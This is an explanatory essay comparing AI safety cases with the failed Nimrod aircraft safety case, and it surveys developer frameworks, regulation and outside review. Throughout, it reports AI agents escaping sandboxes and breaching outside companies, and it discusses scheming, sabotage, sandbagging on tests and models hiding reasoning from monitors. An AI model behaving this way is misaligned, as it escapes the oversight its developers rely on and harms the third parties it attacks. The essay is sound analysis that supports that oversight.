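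The top-level claim is that the system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk. Below it, the developer makes a separate claim for each domain of risk, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the system. The template develops only the claim about cyberattacks.

The template then divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer lists the threats, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model would be dangerous if it made this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to choose the easiest threats, reasoning that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder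 ones.

The developer cannot test a model's ability to attack a power station on a real one, so it substitutes test tasks. For this threat the tasks would be "capture the flag" exercises, in which the participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer uses expert opinion or experiments with human participants to show that success in the exercises predicts success in real attacks.

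The developer then measures how well the model performs alone, how well it performs under a person's supervision, and how well people perform with its help. The claim at the bottom of the tree is precise enough to check, for instance that the model did not beat the apprentices' score on a set of flaw-finding tasks. The developer must also show that it ran the tests properly.

Tests can settle only the bottom claim. Each step above it depends on somebody's judgement.

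| Step | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Overall claim | How much risk is acceptable, given the benefits |
| Domains of risk | Whether a domain is missing, and whether several acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one |
| Threats | Whether the list includes the easiest routes to harm |
| Test tasks | Whether the exercises resemble real attacks closely enough |
| Results | Whether the testers brought out everything the model could do |

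Suppose, with invented figures, that apprentices solve 16 of 40 exercises on average, while people without expertise solve four alone and nine with the model. Nine is well below 16, so the claim holds. But suppose the testers allowed only one attempt at each exercise, and the model had a 5% chance of solving a particular exercise on each attempt. If its attempts were independent, it would have a 64% chance of solving that exercise within 20 attempts. An attacker who can make 20 attempts is therefore more dangerous than the test suggests.

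Choosing the easiest threats also assumes that tasks that are hard for people are hard for the model. A model might fail an exercise that an apprentice finds simple but do well at one that takes an expert weeks, for instance because it can read a million lines of code without tiring.

Novel attacks need different treatment because developers can't test for attacks nobody has imagined. Instead, the developer presents evidence that it watches for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can respond quickly. Feakins and colleagues objected that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, with no argument to connect them. This gap matters because evidence that the developer would notice an attack and react to it doesn't establish that the model can't carry one out. Reacting is also much harder if the developer has published the model for anyone to download,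 as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, because it can't recall the copies.

They presented the template as a proof of concept and said that some of its claims could be false. In 2024, developers mostly argued, openly or implicitly, that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. OpenAI can no longer make that argument about cyberattacks for its most capable models. In July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities, its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

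### Arguments from control

AISI adopted safety cases as a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers have since worked on arguments for models capable enough to do harm. In their sketch of a control safety case, a hypothetical developer uses an AI agent internally and must show that it won't leak sensitive information. A team of testers builds a version that tries to leak data, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop it. The argument depends on the testers having tried hard enough and on the safeguards working as well in daily use as in the test.

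OpenAI's current approach during training is close to a control argument. OpenAI's statement *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

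The guidelines that came with the statement cover training methods, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, and should use both AI agents and people to check training data. They should also track whether models realise they are being tested, and set levels of this awareness that would block further work. The automated graders that score a model's answers should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions there.

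OpenAI recommended testing containment by using partly trained models to attack its own sealed environments and find weaknesses. It also recommended monitoring agents with tamper-proof records of what they do, and with a live system that alerts someone on call and automatically pauses a run before the model causes harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer would need further safety arguments before letting its staff or the public use the model.

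OpenAI had by then stopped training its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet through a misconfiguration. It barred frontier training runs from the internet and resumed them on 1 October, three days after the statement, Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. A control argument needs testers to find weaknesses like these, but after each one the developer has to check whether its earlier claims about containment still hold.

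In November the company went further and said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by its own employees, and public release), with a safety review before a model can move to the next. In the research stage the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet depend on a model's good behaviour, which becomes more important as the model gains wider access. In Clymer's terms, OpenAI starts with control and adds trustworthiness, which is harder to test, when more people are exposed to the risk.

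### Who checks the developers

Google DeepMind has made the most direct commitment to safety cases. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level may go on general release only after a governance body in the company has judged its safety case adequate. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes the framework's examples of such bodies, which include the "Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council". These bodies can refuse to approve a release, but they are part of the company that wants to release the model.

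In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. This would be a safety case for one kind of danger, identifying the most immediate risks and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Under the policy, high-risk decisions would also go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's ordinary shareholders.

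In October 2025 Anthropic published a partial example of a safety case, a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would secretly sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and probably couldn't carry out complex sabotage without being caught. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed the report. The report covered only that risk from that model, and it came out about five months after the model's release, too late for readers to use it to stop the launch.

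Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, linked to a redacted version of the August report in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), as part of the company's effort to inform the public about risks. Readers can question the reasoning in a redacted report, but they can't check evidence that the company has removed.

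OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model's safety, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. OpenAI said that their first assessments would complement its safety cases.

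Apollo's assessment shows how an outsider could test such a case. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. The team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Much of the case depends on the last claim, because if a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record in tests and daily use would be weak evidence that it had never attempted subversion.

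Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

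The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. The November terms fall short of that because OpenAI decides what each evaluation needs. Even so, they give outsiders a much better view than a finished document would.

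### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report covers all four of Buhl's components if its test results count as evidence, although the code doesn't use the term "safety case". The developer doesn't need the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model, but the European Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

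California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using models internally. A developer can comply by describing how it assesses risk, without arguing that a particular model is safe enough. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will similarly require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents.

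In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might evade human oversight. When it announced the framework, OpenAI (2026) said that some of its internal practices went beyond current legal requirements.

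| Arrangement | Who writes | Who reads | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Company staff | Governance bodies in the company | The same bodies |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Company staff | The public, in redacted form | Anthropic's own leadership |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Company staff | Internal reviewers, with outside assessors examining related evidence | OpenAI, under the oversight of a board committee |
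| EU code | The developer | The AI Office | The Commission, after release |
| California's act | The developer | The public and, for internal use, the state | Nobody before release, though the state can seek penalties |
| New York's act | The developer | The public and the state | Nobody before release |

Britain, where the method originated, has not given its AI institute the power to refuse either. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, acknowledges that AI has progressed faster than several practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. But AISI said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and would help the industry agree on good practice.

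### Proposals for an outside veto

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require developers to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that the government could also block training or use if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

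Amodei did not rely on voluntary promises, because one company breaking its word could put the public at risk. Anthropic has adopted some of the measures itself. It has begun to assess risks from internal training and use, and it postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's behaviour.

Hours later OpenAI published its own proposal, which is closer to a requirement for safety cases but vaguer about enforcement. Companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

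The choice of measure matters because a company would have to make its safety case only when the measure showed a model was near a limit. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the improvement models gain by reasoning step by step. If regulators relied on perplexity alone, a model could become much more dangerous through better reasoning without triggering a new safety case.

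Neither proposal is law. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation in the United States has "largely stalled". However, the Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill, take control of Congress in January 2027.

Some people who want AI development to slow down oppose using safety cases to slow it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considered a scheme in which outside auditors review a developer's argument before a model's release, and the company halts development until it has answered their objections. He doubted that anyone yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He would have objected even to a perfect test of whether a release was safe, because thieves could steal a model or the method of building it before any release,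 and a company that waits until its models are nearly too dangerous may be unable to stop in time. A rule that applies only to releases could also discourage companies from releasing models or testing them on risky tasks, so the public would know less about what the models can do.

Drawing on safety engineering, Feakins and colleagues similarly objected that most AI safety cases concern the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries start the safety case at the beginning of development. Reviewing the argument before each training run, as OpenAI proposed in September, would address much of this objection and part of Westover's. It would not protect a developer's methods from theft unless the developer also had to make a case for its own security.

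As a stopgap, Westover would prefer a rule that needs no safety argument, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Amodei's outline includes a milder version, under which a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. An inspector could enforce either kind of rule by checking when the company finished the model and when its researchers began to use it.

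## Which Nimrod failures could recur in AI safety cases

Few AI developers have published a full safety case, so the evidence on how one could fail comes from a handful of papers and several incidents in 2026. The most useful example is one that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because outside safety engineers later reviewed it in detail. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged the argument by the standard they would apply to a real deployment decision. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research.

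DeepMind claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled people. A model has basic situational awareness if it knows enough about its own circumstances to realise, for example, that somebody is monitoring it. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both are necessary, a model that lacks either cannot cause severe harm by scheming. But if a model could cause severe harm without them, the test results would not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe.

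| DeepMind's claim | Its evidence | The reviewers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Expert consensus, citing two sources | The sources show that awareness affects safety, not that this level is the minimum |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | A comparison with human employees | An intuitive analogy, with counterexamples |
| The model lacks that stealth | Tests on substitute tasks | Moderate support for the tasks tested, weak support for real use |
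| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Tests on substitute tasks | Moderate support for the behaviour tested, weak support for real use |

The reviewers thought these gaps reflected the state of the whole field, and they praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

### A conclusion settled in advance

People at BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the Nimrod IPT assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects something similar at AI companies. In his view, writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He thought this problem would be worse because the company very likely wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, and would want the document to make the company look good.

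AI developers have no 30-year record to trust, but a short record can also reassure people. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But weeks of use can rule out only frequent disasters. A model that caused a catastrophe once every ten years on average would still have a 99% chance of going five weeks without one.

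METR's reasoning is still better than the Nimrod team's, because METR stated how much it was relying on the record and had examined the rest of the argument. But ordinary use may not include the rare conditions in which a model would behave badly, just as most Nimrod sorties did not include air-to-air refuelling.

One remedy is to ask someone to argue that the system is unsafe. Barrett's team took this approach from Leveson and wrote three "counter-cases" against deploying Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, they argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked dangerous abilities. In another, they disputed the reliance on human oversight, since AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and tired or rushed reviewers tend to trust the output. In the last, they objected that DeepMind had tested its product but offered no evidence about the processes and organisation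 that produced it.

AI companies face at least as much pressure to reach a predetermined conclusion as BAE Systems did. But the conclusion is not always predetermined. OpenAI, for example, says it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### A description that does not match the system

The Nimrod Safety Case wrongly stated that a duct was hot only during engine starts, and it described a fire suppression system that did not exist. The closest counterpart in AI is a test environment that its owners wrongly believe to be isolated. Developers train and test models in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet and other systems. In 2026, several sandboxes turned out to have a way out.

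In July, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In September, another OpenAI model reached the live internet during training by exploiting misconfigured DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

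No published safety case seems to have covered these environments. OpenAI still described safety cases as a goal in late September, after both of its incidents, and the framework it published in May did not cover most test environments. The parts of Anthropic's reports that METR reviewed concerned sabotage by a model and the risks of automating AI research, not whether a sandbox is sealed.

The incidents therefore show that developers can be wrong about their own systems, but not that a safety case would have hidden the error. If OpenAI had written down the claim that its agents had no route to the internet, somebody might have tested it, or everyone might have trusted it untested, as people trusted the Nimrod's fire suppression.

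DeepMind's paper had a related weakness. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Search. Nobody can check a description this vague against the real system. The reviewers wanted developers to supply a model of the system and of the setting where people would use it.

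The best remedy is a physical check, like looking inside the dry bay. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a good test of what today's models can do, though a later model may find a route they missed. This failure has the closest parallel in AI of all the Nimrod failures, because the incidents have already happened.

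### Estimates that incidents contradict

The leak rate in the Nimrod Safety Case did not match the leaks that ground crews were recording. AI developers seldom give such rates, so there are fewer numbers to check against incidents. But DeepMind's argument depended on a claim about the past, that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind concluded from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm.

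Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples in which a company's staff caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million.

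DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. By that standard the CrowdStrike outage was severe, though the Knight Capital loss was not, and one example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Both incidents were mistakes and DeepMind's argument concerned deliberate harm, but this is a weak defence because a saboteur could make the same change and call it a mistake.

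Minor incidents can also reveal errors in an assessment. METR noted some low-severity misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's behavioural assessment had missed, and inferred that similar problems might remain undetected. A developer could estimate the share of problems its assessment misses. Suppose ten problems come to light during use and the assessment had caught seven of them. It would then be missing about three in ten problems of that kind. This estimate would be too low for serious problems if a model tries harder to hide them.

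OpenAI tested its new monitoring on a replay of the recorded activity from the July incident. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is an easy test, since OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident and already knew what had happened. The September escape is better evidence because it was a new incident. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

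The Nimrod comparison holds only in part, because the RAF had decades of fuel leaks that nobody had counted properly, while AI developers have had few serious incidents to count. The greater danger for AI developers is a safety case that contains no estimate an incident could prove wrong.

### Unfinished work presented as finished

BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "Open" and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The published AI documents have been more candid. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* says that some disagreements with its reviewers remained, and that more time and discussion could have settled some of them. Anthropic released the report anyway because it thought the subject was urgent.

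DeepMind also listed doubts about its own argument but said the argument would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why that risk was acceptable. This resembles how the IPT graded Hazard H73 as Tolerable before anyone had finished the analysis, except that readers of DeepMind's paper can see the doubts.

Calling a document a "safety case" can make it seem more complete than it is. OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases only seven weeks after saying it was building towards them. Other industries refined the method over decades, so OpenAI's first versions are probably modest. They may still be useful, as long as the people approving a model know what is missing.

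Barrett and colleagues recommended that reviewers form their own opinion of a developer's argument, then ask the developer which parts are weakest. A developer could also state on the first page of its safety case how many doubts remain unresolved. On published evidence, developers have not repeated BAE Systems' concealment, but the public cannot judge unpublished safety cases.

### Reviewers with too little time or access

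QinetiQ signed off without reading BAE Systems' reports, although it could have read them. Outside reviewers of AI companies have so far read carefully, but they see only what the company chooses to provide.

Each of the six people on Barrett's team spent about one day a week for three months on a single round of comments, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers never saw the hazard analysis behind the paper, if one existed, so they spent much of their time working out how the model could cause harm.

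METR had much more information. Its full review (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it an unredacted report, a draft of an internal team's critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's reviewers also had to comment on whether the redactions were justified. But Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* states that the company planned to publish the report shortly after launching Claude Opus 4.6, so METR's public review came too late to inform the launch.

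The reviews affected Anthropic's reports, whereas QinetiQ's signature changed nothing in the Nimrod reports. METR reviewed a February version of the sabotage report and a March revision, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the revision. In May, METR (2026) described the same pattern for the automated AI research section of another Anthropic report.

Access also makes auditors dependent on the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the depth of access as a central difficulty, and notes that evaluations are costly and often rely on privileged access to the developer's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors' payment not depend on their results and that lead auditors own no shares in the company. It concedes that payment rules alone are not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or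 continued access depends on favourable findings. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ "compliant", and this kind of dependence could make an AI auditor compliant too, even if it reads the whole safety case.

Time will probably become the harder problem. If a company released a new model every two months and each review took three, the reviewers could finish before a release only by starting while the developer was still training the model.

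### A regulator that cannot question the author

The Nimrod had no regulator independent of the MOD, and governments still have little power to block the release of an AI model. Buhl and colleagues, quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, wrote that besides that power, governments would need a body that could receive safety cases securely and staff who could review them.

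Without a regulator, nobody has the authority to decide how much harm is acceptable. DeepMind has reasonably said that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe, but no public body had done so, and the reviewers had to set their own threshold before they could start.

Barrett and colleagues wrote that in a closer exchange with DeepMind, they might have quickly rejected the safety case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing material before reviewing it further. A regulator with the power to refuse a safety case could do this routinely. If QinetiQ or the IPT had done so in 2004, BAE Systems would have had to finish assessing hazard H73 or admit that it had not.

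The MOD was BAE Systems' customer and could have demanded any document it wanted, but a government usually lacks that power over an AI developer.

### A warning that changes nothing

After the duct burst on XV227, the IPT let crews keep using the cooling pack, and nobody reopened the safety case. OpenAI reacted much more strongly to the Hugging Face incident. It paused work in its research clusters that let models run code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

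OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations that involved tools, for models above a set capability level. When the system escalates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored, an expense of the kind the IPT avoided.

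To OpenAI's credit, the comparison mostly does not hold for this failure. OpenAI had tightened its sandboxes by September, but a model still found a different way out. Learning from one incident was not enough, just as new ducts after XV227 would not have made the Nimrod safe.

The same failure could occur less dramatically when a developer applies an old safety case to a new model. METR (2025) noted that Anthropic meant its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to apply to future models within a stated scope. DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will also lack the dangerous ability. Both rules save work, but they depend on someone noticing when the old case no longer fits a new model. Barrett and colleagues want each safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. An equivalent note under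 H73 in the Nimrod's hazard log would have required reopening the entry if a duct burst.

### Who should write the safety case

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases written in-house because consultants knew too little about the aircraft and the documents tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted.

An AI developer that writes its own safety case meets Haddon-Cave's "home-grown" test, since nobody knows the model better. But the developer fills the roles of both BAE Systems and the RAF, because it designs the model, profits from it and often operates it. The air and ground crews whom Haddon-Cave wanted to involve knew the aircraft and had a personal stake in its safety. An AI developer's staff know the model, but most of the people at risk from a dangerous model work elsewhere.

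Suppose, for illustration, that a release would earn a company £2 billion but carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the public £5 trillion. The expected harm is £5 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the release is bad for society overall. But a company worth £100 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only £100 million. The release therefore looks very profitable to the company, even if its staff estimate the risk honestly.

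Outsiders given this work would again know too little to do it well. Greenblatt preferred to have the risk report written by a group that has no financial ties to the company but works inside it, ideally with the same access as employees. He thought staff might trust this group less, and the company might share less information internally if it could end up in a critical report. He was also unsure that outsiders would do much better than employees at the companies with stronger safety teams.

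Barrett and colleagues recommended that the organisation, rather than individuals, should be the author of a safety case, in a culture that does not punish people for raising problems. This conflicts somewhat with the Nimrod reforms, which made named duty holders answer for risks. If only the organisation signs, no individual is responsible for refusing to sign a weak case, but people who fear blame may hide their doubts. To combine the two approaches, the organisation can be the author while one senior person, whom Feakins and colleagues call the "risk owner", formally accepts the remaining risk.

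The developer should therefore write the safety case, since it has the necessary knowledge. Outsiders should write the opposing case, and someone who does not profit from the release should decide between the two.

### The critics and the replies

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. Researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but that justification works only if AI safety cases use the techniques of those industries. None of the AI safety case papers they surveyed had been through formal peer review, which suggests how new the field is.

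Feakins and colleagues argued that AI safety cases start too late, and that evidence of safety should include decisions made during development. They wrote that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI developer could offer similar evidence, such as having removed material about weapons from the training data. Feakins and colleagues sketched an argument in GSN with evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. They also rejected the idea that an organisation's culture matters only for less capable systems, which they thought was implied by work from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute. They argued that the organisation matters more as systems become more capable and opaque.

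Barrett's team made much the same point in its counter-case about testing the product alone. The Nimrod example supports both, because the worst faults were in how people planned, reviewed and accepted the work. But the comparison with aircraft makes the evidence that an AI developer could collect during development look stronger than it is. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing from its design, but developers cannot reliably predict from their training choices what a model will do. AI safety cases will therefore have to rely more on testing.

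Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on extreme risks. They observed that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity of the harm seems infinite, and suggested that ALARP eases this difficulty. But ALARP helps only after somebody has put a limit on the harm. If the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk is grossly disproportionate, so the developer could never stop reducing it.

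They also disputed a claim by Bowen and colleagues that, under the MOD's 1997 standards, an evaluator needed only to confirm one compelling safety case and could then stop testing. The claim is wrong about the rules, which require safety work throughout a system's life, but it is close to what happened to the Nimrod Safety Case after March 2005.

Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report would collect the evidence for and against a catastrophe, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees, but would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Feakins and colleagues replied that he was repeating an old debate in safety engineering, and that a proper safety case also gathers evidence of risk throughout development. Their reply answers his worry about the method but not his prediction that companies will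 use it badly.

Greenblatt also considered the objection that his proposal no longer puts the burden of proof on developers. Evidence about AI risks is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for it. If critics must prove danger, instead of companies having to prove safety, missing evidence becomes a reason to continue rather than to stop. Greenblatt agreed that developers should bear the burden, but he expected a demand for safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubted that pointing out their flaws would move anyone to strong action. He thought a company might include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it. He also thought a company should say so when it can no longer argue convincingly that its models are safe.

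The Nimrod case partly supports both sides. The demand for a safety case produced a bad one, as Greenblatt would predict. But BAE Systems' hazard log, with its many Open entries, was a fairly accurate record of what nobody knew. The IPT did not act on it, and publishing evidence helps only if somebody has to respond to it.

OpenAI stopped work in 2026 after its agents attacked another company, not because someone had found a gap in an argument. This fits Greenblatt's view of what makes companies act.

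Joshua Clymer, who had sorted AI safety arguments into four types, disagreed with Greenblatt about the effect on researchers, saying that thinking about safety cases had improved his understanding of how to reduce risks. His example was a model that rarely turns hostile but, when it does, sends its other copies the argument that persuaded it. Tests could easily miss a fault this rare. This problem led him to think that developers might need several AI models with unrelated faults. Trying to prove safety led Clymer to notice a new danger, though he was not defending a product that his employer wanted to sell.

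Clymer still thought risk reports were the better policy for now, because they take less work and restrict companies less. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, complained more broadly that safety researchers concentrate too much on futures in which companies and governments will accept burdensome measures. Both objected that few companies would write a good safety case, but neither claimed that one would be useless.

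### Where the comparison breaks down

The Nimrod's hazard was stable. The duct had run hot in flight since about 1979, so a temperature measured in 2001 would still have been useful in 2006. AI developers replace their models often, so the measurements in a safety case may go out of date sooner. Developers also try to increase some of the abilities that a safety case may depend on the model lacking. For example, Barrett and colleagues pointed out that situational awareness makes a model more useful as a product.

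Inspectors could also see the Nimrod's hazard by opening a panel, but nobody can directly inspect an AI model's abilities. DeepMind's safety case claimed that its model lacked certain abilities, while its tests measured how the model behaved on particular tasks. A model might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and DeepMind did not prove that its model had not done so. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) had already described this as a new kind of challenge for developers. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in its review of Claude Opus 4.6 was over a problem of this kind, that the model might have behaved better when it recognised a test.

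An example shows how much this weakens a clean result. Suppose a safe model always passes a test, and a dangerous model that cannot recognise tests passes 10% of the time. A pass is then useful evidence, because it is ten times as likely from the safe model. If the dangerous model can recognise tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass is only 1.05 times as likely from the safe model. Repeating the test adds little, because the model will probably recognise it again, whereas a duct's temperature does not depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

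Engineers can estimate the chance of a fire by assuming that fuel leaks happen at random, but OpenAI's models found and used weaknesses in their surroundings. If a sandbox has an obscure flaw, random errors might not expose it for years, while a capable agent looking for a way out could find it in an afternoon. Feakins and colleagues noted that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases apart from security cases, which deal with deliberate attackers. A safety case for a capable AI model needs to include both kinds of analysis.

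An AI failure could also be larger in scale than the fire on XV230, which destroyed one aircraft while the other Nimrods kept flying. Copies of an AI model share the same faults and can act at the same time, faster than people can review their actions.

The RAF had warnings from incidents before XV230 was lost, and AI developers now have warnings about escapes from test environments. They have had no such incidents for the worst outcomes they worry about, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and waiting for an incident would be too dangerous.

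Some differences make AI easier to assure. The investigators of XV230 had almost no wreckage to examine, whereas OpenAI could replay its agents' recorded activity after the Hugging Face incident. A developer can also run the same model thousands of times under different conditions, or stop it in the middle of a task, while the Nimrod's crew could not stop the fire.
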